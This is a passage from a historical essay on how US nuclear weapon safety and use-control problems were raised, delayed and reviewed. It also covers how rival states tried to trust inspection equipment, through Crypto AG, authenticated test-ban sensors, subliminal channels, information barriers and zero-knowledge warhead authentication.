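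The accident cases are indirect evidence about locks, but they are useful because the same departments, laboratories and study groups handled both subjects. Officials might act faster on a flaw in a lock than on an accident risk, because an adversary could exploit it, or more slowly, because fewer people would know about it and press for a repair.

### Minority opinions

A safety study group had to attach any member's dissent to its report. Sandia's engineers attended only as technical advisers, so they had to persuade a voting member to adopt their objection. Stevens counted dozens of minority opinions filed between 1960 and 1975. The only civilian voter, from the Atomic Energy Commission or its successor, submitted more than 90 percent of them. In about 30 percent of cases, at least one military member joined the dissent, usually the officer from the joint defense agency's Field Command,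 which shared a base with Sandia.

The number of dissents fell over the years, which could mean that the groups disagreed less or that dissenters had stopped trying. Stevens adds a third explanation, that many of the most serious disagreements began with one member and became the majority view, and that the reports do not identify these. The number of minority opinions is therefore a poor measure of how well the groups listened.

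One dissent, in 1970, did concern a deliberate act. Three members of the group studying the Navy's Polaris A3 missile objected that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the missile and make it fly. After the Navy proposed some immediate measures, the two military dissenters withdrew their objections, but Richard Shay, the commission's member, kept his. With help from Sandia's metallurgists, he prepared a demonstration that the existing protection was weak, and the commission arranged for him to brief Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who had set the numerical safety limits. The Navy eventually had to change hardware and procedures throughout the fleet, at a cost of millions of dollars.

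This is probably the best public example of the internal system successfully handling a use-control problem. Shay had physical evidence that others could check, so he did not have to rely on his reputation or on votes. His agency did not own the missile, and it later gave him a raise, partly for this work.

The system could also accept bad news about a weapon not yet in service. In May 1972 the Army's safety committee found unanimously that the design for Safeguard, a missile-defense system, did not meet the accident standard. The Army had conducted four preliminary studies since 1965 and had not carried out most of their hundred or so recommendations. The finding threatened the schedule, and the Army's project office challenged it. At the hearing in Walske's office, the committee's chairman told him that his numerical limits were irrelevant because the committee applied only qualitative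 standards.

Walske ordered a joint technical assessment. It found that a single electrical fault could have set off launch functions in one of Safeguard's missiles, and engineers fixed the problem. They could not fix some other problems in time, so the safety rules kept crews from connecting the warhead until the missile was about to go into its silo. The Army accepted the inconvenience. It still needed approval to deploy the system, which gave the people reporting problems some leverage that they lacked with weapons already on alert.

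### The Fowler letter

By the end of 1973 Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, had reviewed the stockpile in light of what the laboratory had learned about fires and crashes. He concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft posed a high risk. Many of them were on quick reaction alert, loaded on aircraft ready to take off. Peurifoy wanted to fit the older bombs with Sandia's new safety system.

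The first resistance came from inside Sandia. When the proposal reached the laboratory's top managers in February 1974, their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition, according to Stevens. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that recommending a retrofit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research, and their view prevailed.

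In April, Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who directed the civilian agency's weapons work. Graves listened but did not take it up. Peurifoy and Fowler then decided to put their concerns on the formal record, and Fowler sent Graves a letter dated November 15, 1974.

The Fowler letter, known to some people at the Pentagon as the Halloween letter, called for a joint program from 1975 to 1985 to retire or retrofit seven types of weapon and replace four others. In the meantime, Sandia recommended telling the Secretary of Defense about the risk and keeping aircraft loaded with these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

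Stevens describes most of the response as delay disguised as detailed studies. Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, came to Sandia to see hardware damaged in fires and crashes, and reportedly reacted angrily. Cotter was a former Sandia engineer, so unfamiliarity with the laboratory's work cannot explain his reaction.

The studies were serious, however. In May 1975 the Pentagon approved a joint safety evaluation of the whole stockpile, and Stevens himself praises the evaluation's technical quality. The trouble came after the Energy Department sent the Pentagon a modernization plan in September 1978. By March 1979 the Pentagon had endorsed the goal but accepted only two of the proposed retrofits. It asked for further studies of ten weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17 others. In April 1980 Sandia's president told a House committee that the budget did not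 include the money for the program.

The Pentagon preferred to replace old weapons, and would consider retrofits only where they did not interfere with producing new ones. This policy was defensible, because the plants had limited capacity and a new weapon might improve safety, use control and military performance together. But it made the safety of an old weapon depend on when its replacement arrived, and replacements were often delayed.

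A presidential task group under William Clark criticized the delay in 1985. It reported that engineers had identified the technical means of improvement in 1973, and found it "distressing" that modifications had begun only in 1984. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) quotes the task group and endorses its findings.

By 1988 technicians had fitted improved safety systems to the B28 and B53 bombs on alert, although these still did not meet the modern criteria, and the Air Force had replaced the B61-1 with the safer B61-7. The U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy identified one remaining system on bomber alert that had no improved protection against an accidental nuclear detonation.

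### The W69 on alert

That system was the SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile with a W69 warhead. B-52, FB-111 and B-1B bombers carried it. Sandia's engineers worried that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation.

In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programs, and invited the Nuclear Weapons Council to a briefing at Sandia. He got no reply. In March, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's under secretary, who agreed that it was serious, said that both cabinet secretaries should have been briefed, and then named Wade as the right person to act.

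That July a review panel under Gordon Moe, whose firm worked for the Energy Department, warned that the potential for a nuclear weapon accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the department and the Pentagon resolved the outstanding issues. In early 1989, shortly before he left Sandia, Welber signed one more letter. His staff had addressed the draft to the under secretary. Nobody suppressed its warning, but Welber softened it and sent the letter to Wade instead, to protect relations with the office Sandia reported to. Wade did not answer this one either.

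Sandia's staff also tried to get the W69 into the annual surety report to the president for 1988. Stevens says they met "a wall of resistance" from junior military officers on the staffs of both departments. The finished report included the missile and called it a concern of both departments. Its public text said that a safer missile, the SRAM II, would replace the W69 between 1993 and 1998, but did not mention that Sandia had been objecting to older air-delivered weapons since 1974.

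The problem reached the cabinet largely by chance. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989 while campaigning for a colleague in New Mexico, and Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn asked whether James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, knew about the problem, and offered to raise it with Watkins on a trip the two of them were about to take. The department then rehired Moe to brief Watkins and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. Moe wanted Peurifoy to come with him, but Peurifoy's superiors at first refused to approve the trip.

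A July 13 briefing for the two secretaries led the Nuclear Weapons Council to create a committee on weapon safety. More importantly, the Energy Department determined that year, after reassessing the older weapons, that it could no longer verify that some of them met the military's safety standards. It could not predict how these weapons would behave in a fire or a severe impact, and it maintained that operating rules could not fully make up for missing safety features.

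The statement did not take any weapon out of service, but a new procedure required the services to assess every system that used one of these weapons. If a service could neither verify that a system met the standards nor reasonably modify it, the two departments would evaluate the risk together, the military would explain the benefit of keeping it, and the Secretary of Defense would decide. This made it harder to approve an old weapon simply because nobody had proved it unsafe.

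In their report for 1989, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy told the president that they wanted to remove the SRAM-A but had operational reasons to wait. Its replacement, the SRAM II, was several years away, and even with priority funding they could not finish replacing the old missile before 1998. Meanwhile, the Air Force had imposed restrictions that it expected to reduce the risk significantly.

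The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, required a joint study of the missile to estimate specific probabilities. The Energy Department had long held that nobody could calculate them for hardware whose behavior in an accident was unpredictable. The department's member of the safety study group had already given a minority opinion that the system did not meet the standards. The joint study's estimates, which appeared in July 1990, supported his conclusion.

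By then the missile was off alert. In the spring, members of Congress had questioned the directors of the three weapons laboratories, who expressed concern. In late May, *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the SRAM-A on alert, and described the quarrel between the departments. In early June, more than 15 years after the Fowler letter, Cheney ordered crews to unload the missiles. He made the peacetime ban permanent in December.

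Publicity seems to have mattered a great deal, since Cheney acted within weeks of the newspaper story and did not wait for the joint study. But the Cold War was also ending, which made the missile much easier to give up. The departments had been waiting for its replacement, the SRAM II, but President George H. W. Bush canceled it in September 1991, before it entered service. Officials in the 1970s and early 1980s could not have known that the country would manage without it.

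Stevens is a partisan source. He was a consultant to Peurifoy, helped Moe prepare his arguments and admits that others may interpret the events differently. The official reports confirm the main facts: the warnings, the long delay and the lack of a replacement. They contain less about how the dispute affected the people involved. Moe left his firm, which depended on military business, and according to Stevens his persistence had displeased people in that business.

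Two other episodes count in the system's favor. In 1975 the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore told the government that new analysis suggested a problem with how it stored weapons, even though critics might have taken this as an admission that the laboratories had failed. In 1990 the departments quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells to remove a serious safety concern. The shells needed only a technical change, whereas removing the SRAM-A meant giving up a capability the Air Force wanted to keep.

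### When operators bypass a sound device

The B61-5 bomb was the first to have most of the latest improvements in safety, security and control, but the Air Force wanted to bypass one of its two safety components while the bomb stood alert on the old F-4 fighter.

Sandia objected in December 1977. Stray voltages from F-4s had reached weapons at least five times in the previous four years, and had once operated a safety component. Energy Department headquarters told Sandia to stop replying directly and to send its comments through the department's Albuquerque office, which had already approved interim rules without consulting Sandia. Jack Howard, Sandia's executive vice president, protested strongly.

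At Stevens's suggestion, headquarters arranged a review at an air base in West Germany. Leon Smith, who cast Sandia's vote, went along with a recommendation to approve the rules. He also objected in writing, telling headquarters that crews could leave the safety component working until the last opportunity before takeoff and still be ready in time. The objection did not change the outcome, and Stevens is certain that the F-4's approaching retirement from the mission helped persuade Sandia not to take the dispute higher.

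A more famous dispute concerns the Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile. Its warheads had no PALs, but its launch system required a code that was supposed to prevent crews from firing without authority. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the code to all zeros so that it would never delay a launch. He said the code was still all zeros when he served in the early 1970s.

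The Air Force has denied that it ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair was recalling his own experience about three decades later, and the Air Force, which should have better records, has a reputation to protect. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the crews' old checklists and code records.

If Blair was right, the lock itself may have worked perfectly even though every launch crew knew the code. A blackhat team that examined only the hardware could have attacked it for years and correctly reported that it was strong. To learn whether a lock restrains anyone, an evaluator must also find out who chose the code, who knows it and how the operators have set the equipment, and must recheck periodically because any of these can change.

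### What cleared outsiders could do

Cleared outsiders can read secret findings without working for the organizations that produced them. The five bodies below differed widely in what they could see and what they told the public.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Public output | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77 | Continuing, by law | Members of Congress | Selective | Helped prompt the first PALs |
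| Drell panel, 1990 | Classified briefings on weapon safety | Three physicists reporting to Congress | Open report with a classified section on individual weapons | Policy statement by both secretaries in 1991 |
| Kirkpatrick committee, 1990–92 | Weapons, command system and use control | Outside chair, chartered by the Secretary of Defense | Heavily redacted report | Coded control devices on missile submarines |
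| National Academies study, 2015 | Peer review at the weapons laboratories | Scientific advisers from outside the laboratories | Open report | Addressed review practices, not a particular lock |
| Failsafe review, ordered for fiscal 2022 | Weapons, command and warning systems | Independent committee required by law | No findings reported by NTI | Unclear |

The Joint Committee had the strongest position. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully and currently informed, so it did not need an invitation, and it could press the president to act, as it did over weapons in Europe. Congress abolished it in 1977. By the time of the W69 dispute, the subject had passed to committees that also oversaw many other military programs.

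The armed services committees of Congress recruited the Drell panel in June 1990, just as the SRAM-A came off alert. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired it, with Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. Foster brought knowledge of weapons, but his background also made the panel less of an outsider. Stevens, who had spent decades inside the system, considered the panel's report the first broad account of nuclear weapon safety that the public could easily obtain.

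The panel published unwelcome facts. Only about half the stockpile had the modern system against accidental detonation. Three-dimensional computer calculations, which had recently become possible, had exposed errors in older two-dimensional ones, and for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. Among the weapons without the modern system, the panel said the W69 had caused the greatest concern. It also questioned the design of the Navy's new W88 warhead, which used the more sensitive type of explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. It kept its fuller discussion of individual weapons in a classified section.

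It also explained why the internal system had been slow. The service that used a weapon always chaired its safety study group, and most members usually reported to that service, which gave them career conflicts of interest. The Pentagon also held two of the three seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council. The Energy Department had left its top weapons post vacant, or filled it only with acting officials, for more than three years.

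The House Armed Services Committee panel proposed joint red teams to challenge every weapon's design and operation. A weapon's developers could not serve on these teams, and the teams could take unresolved disputes directly to the two secretaries. The panel also proposed a small advisory committee of senior civilians and retired officers, modeled on a British one, to oversee all surety reviews. It wrote that in any dispute, the burden should be on proving that a system was safe. These proposals would have helped with locks too, but Congress had asked the panel to emphasize safety, and the panel's public report does not assess any PAL.

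Cheney and Watkins issued a joint policy statement on surety in 1991, as the panel had recommended. The council's new safety committee, formed before the panel's report, did not last. According to Stevens, the departments sent increasingly junior officials to its meetings, and in 1994 the council merged it into another committee over the written objection of an Energy Department member.

Cheney chartered a committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to examine whether the command system could prevent unauthorized use and still carry out an authorized order in time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes the review in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee considered both cryptographically coded locks for all nuclear weapons at sea and devices that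 could destroy a missile or bomb after launch. To protect its independence, it heard from experts outside the government, used red teams and took account of dissenting views in its study groups.

Most of the committee's findings are still classified, but later changes to the hardware give some evidence of what followed. In 1989 no submarine missile warhead had a use-control design feature. Pentagon documents from 1994 and 1995 mention plans to add coded control devices to missile submarines, and NTI concludes from secondary sources that the Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997. This was a substantial change, because internal reviews had accepted submarines without such locks for three decades. NTI found little public information about the committee's recommendations on destruct devices or what came of those recommendations.

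Citizens can read most of the argument in Drell's review and judge it, but Kirkpatrick's review is redacted, so they have to infer its argument from what the Navy did later. Kirkpatrick's review may have had the greater effect on use control. Outsiders were therefore useful to the government despite the secrecy, but the public was left with little means of judging their work.

Outsiders can also have influence without weapons expertise. In 1993 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress had created to oversee the Energy Department's plants, turned to work on assembled weapons. None of its five original members had helped develop or produce a weapon. The department's offices and laboratories were deadlocked over new surety standards, and Stevens credits pressure from the board with breaking the deadlock. His account is more credible because he did not admire the board's approach.

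The 2015 study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had a narrower focus on how well the weapons laboratories review each other's work. This kind of peer review supplies expertise that few outsiders have, but it keeps criticism within a small community. The U.S. Code requires teams with experts from the other two laboratories to challenge each laboratory's assessments, but the teams submit their results to the head of the laboratory they have challenged, who then reports to the cabinet secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council. This works if the head passes on uncomfortable findings in full, and Welber's softened letter is a reason not to assume that.

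Congress later ordered another broad outside review in the defense act for fiscal 2022, which required the Secretary of Defense to charter an independent committee on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems. The Biden administration announced in October 2022 that the Pentagon would commission the review, according to NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022). The main new concern was cyberattacks.

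NTI had campaigned for the new review. Its co-chair, Sam Nunn, had supported the Kirkpatrick committee when he led the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the group has a stake in presenting such reviews as worthwhile. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* asks Congress to monitor the new review's status and results. The fact sheet names no committee members and reports no findings or completion date. It is unclear whether the new review is finished or has led the government to change anything.

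## How rival states have tried to trust equipment they could not fully inspect

The cleared outsiders who examined American use control were Americans reporting to their own government. A foreign government considering using American equipment had no such examiners of its own, and it had to wonder what else the equipment might do.

### Locks across borders

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to lock its weapons too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been as deadly as an authorized one. They therefore talked about PALs quite openly. In December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the program in a speech at an arms-control symposium in Michigan. He explained the purpose of the locks but not their design. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) reports that the United States "took great pains" to help the Soviet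 Union with nuclear safety and security, even when the Cold War's technological competition was fiercest.

It is less clear whether the Soviet Union took the advice. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, dated the first direct American approach to 1971 and wrote that the Soviets were not interested, because they relied on people watching other people. But Kramer (1995) writes in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that the Soviet Union began fitting its strategic missiles with electronic devices to block unauthorized use in the second half of the 1960s, and that its tactical weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s. If Kramer is right, Soviet engineers had started before the approach Reed described.

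According to Kramer, one lesson Soviet leaders drew from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was that they needed such devices, although he does not consider the crisis the most important influence on their nuclear command arrangements. General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, asked Moscow for authority to prepare tactical nuclear missiles for launch if American troops invaded, and Moscow refused. Pliev could not have acted without help from troops all along the chain of command, but no device in the weapons would have stopped him. This gave Soviet leaders good reason to want locks, whether or not they had heard of McNaughton's speech. Kramer also cautioned that the most important documents were still in Moscow.

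The Soviet Union built its own locks, so it did not have to trust American ones. The United States could not inspect the Soviet locks or tell how good they were.

France received more help on similar terms. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) describes secret talks that began in the early 1970s about improving French warheads. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty restricted what American scientists could tell French scientists, so they used a method called "negative guidance", or "20 questions". The French described an approach, and the Americans indicated whether it was heading in the right direction. France could therefore benefit from American experience without putting an American part in a French warhead.

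The United States was more cautious with China. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share PAL technology, because officials feared that sharing it would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration considered offering Pakistan PALs. Many of the government's nuclear experts favored the idea because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. But government lawyers concluded that helping Pakistan's weapons program, even with protective equipment, would break American and international law. The administration instead spent almost $100 million on training, fences, surveillance systems, helicopters and similar aid. According to Sanger and Broad, the Pakistanis suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would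 let the United States turn the weapons off.

The evidence for that last claim is thin. The article rests on interviews with American officials and nuclear experts, and quotes no Pakistani who expressed the fear. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, repeated the claim but was summarizing the American report. Pakistan's general distrust is better documented. Its president, Pervez Musharraf, told *The New York Times* that his country allowed no "foreign intrusion" in its nuclear facilities, and Pakistan often would not show American officials where or how it used the donated equipment. A former official involved in the program said that "you are never sure what you really accomplished."

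According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington research group, rumors that Pakistan had received PALs after all began in 2003, and Pakistan denied them. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) considered the newspaper's account definitive on that point. Other details of the aid remain uncertain, and *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* calls public descriptions of it fragmentary and occasionally sensationalistic. No public evidence shows that American officials ever planned to hide a disabling feature in a Pakistani lock.

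Harold Agnew realized in 1960 that a coded switch could keep weapons at allied bases under American control. He later told the *Times* that the United States should share its locks with any country that acquired nuclear weapons. His argument addressed the supplier's worry about giving away secrets, but not the recipient's worry about what the locks might contain.

### Crypto AG

Such a recipient could cite at least one good precedent. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines that governments used to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company and had its machines designed so that American and German codebreakers could read the customers' messages.

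Greg Miller (2020) revealed the operation in *The Intelligence Coup of the Century*, a *Washington Post* investigation with German and Swiss broadcasters that drew on internal histories from the CIA and German intelligence. Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The German service left the partnership in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

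Customers could open the machines and still miss the weakness, because it lay in the mathematics. The agencies wanted algorithms that would pass the usual statistical tests and whose flaws would look like ordinary mistakes if anyone found them. Most of the company's own employees did not know who owned it or why some designs came from outside. Swiss neutrality also made the company look safer than an American supplier.

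After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its cipher machines had exposed its messages. The company that supplied them sent an expert, who blamed an older voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main cipher equipment was unbreakable. The suspicion was correct, but Argentina depended on the supplier for the technical knowledge to confirm it, and kept buying the equipment.

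The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto AG's Western connections and protected themselves by never buying its products. The Crypto AG case does not show that the United States would have tampered with a PAL. A hidden switch in a nuclear weapon could have led to a far worse crisis than a weak cipher, and intelligence agencies had less to gain from it. But Pakistan had been a Crypto AG customer, and a government with that experience would have had reason to want more than an assurance.

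### Simmons and the test-ban sensors

Refusing the product works only for a government that can do without it. Arms control often requires one country to accept another's equipment on its soil. The inspected country, usually called the host, fears that the equipment will leak secrets, while the inspecting country fears that the host will make the equipment give false readings.

Gustavus Simmons, who had once led Sandia's blackhat division, worked on this problem for a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Each country would place seismic sensors in the other's territory to detect underground explosions. According to *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), engineers protected the sensors by putting them in a steel tube, lowering it into a drill hole and filling the hole with concrete. The sensors would detect anyone digging toward the tube. Inspectors could also make random visits.

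The data still had to travel from the hole across territory the host controlled. The host could cut the cable and send a recording of a quiet day while it set off an explosion. The inspector therefore needed proof that each message came from the sensor and that nobody had changed it.

Encrypting the sensor's data with a secret key held only by the sensor and the inspector would prevent the host from forging messages. Simmons found this unacceptable because the host could not read the messages either. A treaty might allow the sensor to report only ground movements, but an encrypted message could also contain readings from a hidden microphone or radio receiver, which the host would unknowingly transmit to its rival. Giving the host the key would let it read the messages, but would also let it forge them.

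Public-key cryptography, which researchers developed in the 1970s, uses a pair of mathematically related keys to separate the ability to check a signature from the ability to make one. The sensor signs each message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The host can therefore read the seismic data and compare it with what the treaty allows before passing it on, and the inspector can check that the host has not altered it. Simmons called this "authentication without secrecy".

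If the inspecting country made the private key, it could forge a message that seemed to prove an illegal test. A country could also disown a damaging message it had generated by claiming that the responsible official had defected and forged the signature. The designers therefore had the sensor package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. No official on either side would know the private key, so neither government could forge a message or plausibly blame a defector for one. A third country could also check the signature, which would help in a public dispute over whether a test had taken place.

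Each sensor would produce about 100 million bits of data a day. According to Anderson, that volume was one reason for choosing a digital signature over the one-time authentication codes that military commanders used. The other was the lack of a third party that both sides trusted.

### A hidden channel in the signature

Even when data is readable, the signature attached to it can hide a secret. Simmons discovered this while studying a Carter administration plan to protect American missiles from a Soviet first strike by hiding them. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so an attacker would have to destroy all 1,000. But the Soviet Union would want proof that there were no more than 100 missiles.

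Under the proposed solution, a Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether it held a missile. The sensor would sign this yes-or-no answer, a single bit, and an American facility would relay it to Moscow without revealing which silo it came from. The Soviets could count the missiles but not locate them. The arrangement would fail if hidden data in the sensor's messages could reveal its location, which would take only ten extra bits, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos.

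Anderson illustrates the danger with the Digital Signature Algorithm, a later American standard. Each signature includes a number *r*, which the signer computes from public values *g*, *p* and *q* and a fresh random number *k*:

*r* = (*g*^*k* mod *p*) mod *q*

The formula scrambles *k*, so *r* looks random whichever *k* the signer picks. A dishonest sensor can therefore try values of *k* until ten agreed positions in *r* encode the silo's number. This takes about 1,000 tries on average, which a computer can do easily. The resulting signature is valid, and the host cannot tell that the sensor chose *k* deliberately.

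Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Because of it, a host that can read every message may still not know everything the messages contain. Limiting the sensor to one hidden bit per message would not solve the problem, because ten reports from the same silo would together carry enough hidden information.

The remedy is to use a fully deterministic signature scheme, such as a suitable form of RSA, so that each message has only one correct signature and the host can confirm that the sensor produced it. The parties also have to specify when the sensor transmits and what happens when it breaks down, since a device could send information through the timing of its messages or through deliberate faults.

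The plan, which newspapers called the "missile shell game", was never used. According to Anderson, the two countries later turned to sampling, under which the Russians could name 20 silos to be uncapped for inspection by satellite. Sampling did not require a trusted sensor.

### Information barriers

Inspectors can see whether an open silo holds a missile, but they may also want to know whether a closed container holds a nuclear warhead. They can check this by measuring radiation, because the gamma rays and neutrons from a warhead depend on its materials and their arrangement. For the same reason, a full measurement can reveal secret details of the design. If the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons, sharing the data could also violate the Nonproliferation Treaty.

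An information barrier is hardware and software that makes the secret measurement but releases only an agreed answer. In a typical procedure, the host puts the closed container beside a radiation detector. The detector sends its data to a processor inside a shielded enclosure with no network connection. The processor checks whether the data meet conditions both sides agreed on beforehand. For plutonium, the conditions might be that the ratio of two isotopes shows the material is weapons-grade and that its mass exceeds a certain value. The device then shows a green light for yes or a red light for no. When the operators turn off the power, the measurements disappear.

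The conditions of the measurement need as much care as the electronics. If an inspector could change the mass limit and repeat the measurement, each answer would halve the range of possible masses. Ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width, even though no single answer had revealed a secret. The parties have to fix the limit in advance and choose one that is not itself secret.

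A green light shows only that the item contains weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass, which could be a warhead or a lump of plutonium in a box. Engineers call this kind of check attribute measurement because it tests for a few general properties. The alternative, template comparison, checks whether an item matches a reference warhead, and is harder to fool if the reference is genuine.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, began the Trilateral Initiative to develop such measurements. They wanted the agency to verify that material from dismantled weapons did not return to military use, even while the material was still in classified shapes. By the time the work ended in 2002, the three parties had drafted a model agreement, but neither country signed one with the agency.

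The technical work advanced further than the diplomacy. In August 2000, American specialists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that checked several attributes of plutonium behind an information barrier. Engineers at Sarov, one of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, built another system and demonstrated it to American colleagues with plutonium samples in June 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended. The demonstrations showed that a barrier could turn a sensitive measurement into a simple answer, but neither country had to rely on that answer in a dispute.

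Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 to test whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that warheads had been dismantled. They designed an information barrier jointly, so that engineers from both countries understood every component. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the host and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The mock weapon contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that revealed no weapon secrets, and the barrier had to detect it. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how inspectors could move around a sensitive site under escort. The two countries later developed a version of the barrier for plutonium.

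Exchanging roles was clever because it made British weapons experts depend on equipment and access that somebody else controlled. But because the two countries are allies, neither had a strong motive to sabotage the device. The exercises therefore tested the procedures much better than they tested resistance to a determined cheat.

### Choosing units at random

Even when both states design a device together, whoever builds it might add something that isn't in the drawings. The inspector would like to take the device apart after using it, but the host can't allow that, because traces of the secret measurement might remain inside. If the inspector takes it apart beforehand, the host may worry that he changed something when he reassembled it.

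Random selection avoids this problem. The builder supplies several supposedly identical units, and the other side chooses which to use and which to dismantle. Anderson describes such a procedure, called "cut and choose", for the seismic sensors. The builder does not know the choice in advance, so any unit it alters may be dismantled instead of used.

Suppose the host builds ten units and the inspector picks one for the measurement and dismantles the other nine. If the host alters two or more units, the inspector will dismantle at least one of them. The host's best option is to alter only one, which the inspector will pick for the measurement one time in ten. With *n* units, the chance is 1/*n*. If the host has to cheat in two inspections, each with a new batch of ten, the chance of getting away with it both times falls to one in 100.

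This arithmetic depends on two conditions. The units must stay under joint control, with seals that both sides trust, or the host could swap the chosen unit after the draw. The inspectors who dismantle the rest must also be able to recognize an alteration. If every unit contains the same well-hidden flaw, they can take all but one apart and still miss it. Crypto AG's customers could have dismantled their machines this way and found no differences between them.

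Inspectors can use random selection for warheads too. Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, a Sandia report, considers an arsenal of 1,550. Suppose the owner has replaced *K* of *M* declared warheads with fakes, and inspectors authenticate *N* of them at random. The chance that they find no fake is

(*M* − *K*)/*M* × (*M* − *K* − 1)/(*M* − 1) × … × (*M* − *K* − *N* + 1)/(*M* − *N* + 1)

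If inspectors check 50 warheads and all are genuine, they can be 95 percent confident that the owner has replaced no more than 89 warheads, or 5.7 percent of the arsenal. They can be 99.9 percent confident that the owner has replaced no more than 197.

Eighty-nine warheads could still destroy a country, but Forden notes that many policymakers doubt a government would accept even a 50 percent risk of exposure. By the same formula, an owner would reach that risk after replacing about 21 warheads. Sampling is better at deterring large-scale cheating than at ruling out a few missing warheads, because an owner who replaced just one would face about a 3 percent chance of discovery in a single round of 50.

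### Old processors

Alterations are hardest to find inside a processor. A modern chip contains billions of transistors, and a small malicious circuit could stay inactive until it received a particular signal, then change a result. An inspector who dismantled the device would see a normal part with the right label.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) proposes using chips made before anyone had a reason to sabotage them. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, the 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its designers could hardly have foreseen that somebody would use it to inspect nuclear warheads decades later. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough for specialists to examine under a microscope and compare with known designs.

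One prototype, built with an old processor, recorded the gamma-ray spectrum of a radioactive source and compared it with a stored template. The main practical objection to using such a limited processor was that it might not be able to do the calculation, and the prototype showed that it could. The host and the inspector could each buy old chips on the open market, where neither would control the supply.

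A chip with an old date on it could still be a fake, though. Once a treaty named the 6502, an intelligence service would have a reason to make altered copies and sell them as surplus. Buyers would need to examine samples, which is much easier with a 6502 than with a modern processor. The detector, power supply and circuit boards need checking as well, because a dishonest builder could put the extra circuit there.

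### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier must hold secret data at least briefly. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead authentication* (2014). In cryptography, a "zero-knowledge proof" convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their protocol, the statement is that two warheads are the same.

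In their scheme, a beam of high-energy neutrons passes through a warhead to an array of detectors behind it. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the material in the way, so the pattern is like an X-ray picture and would be secret. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the picture a genuine warhead would produce. If a genuine warhead would add *T* counts to a detector, the host starts that detector at *N* − *T*. A matching warhead then brings it to *N*, and since *N* is the same for every detector, the inspector sees a blank picture.

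Neutron counts fluctuate randomly by an amount that depends on their average, so a careful inspector might recover *T* from the noise. To prevent this, the host makes the starting count fluctuate in the same way. The sum of two independent counts of this type, with averages of *N* − *T* and *T*, behaves exactly like a single count with an average of *N*, so the noise contains no information about the warhead.

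A host might try to pass off a fake warhead by loading the detectors with its negative. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test. If the host has prepared one set for a genuine warhead and the other for a fake, it has to guess which will go where. It has an even chance of succeeding once, but only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

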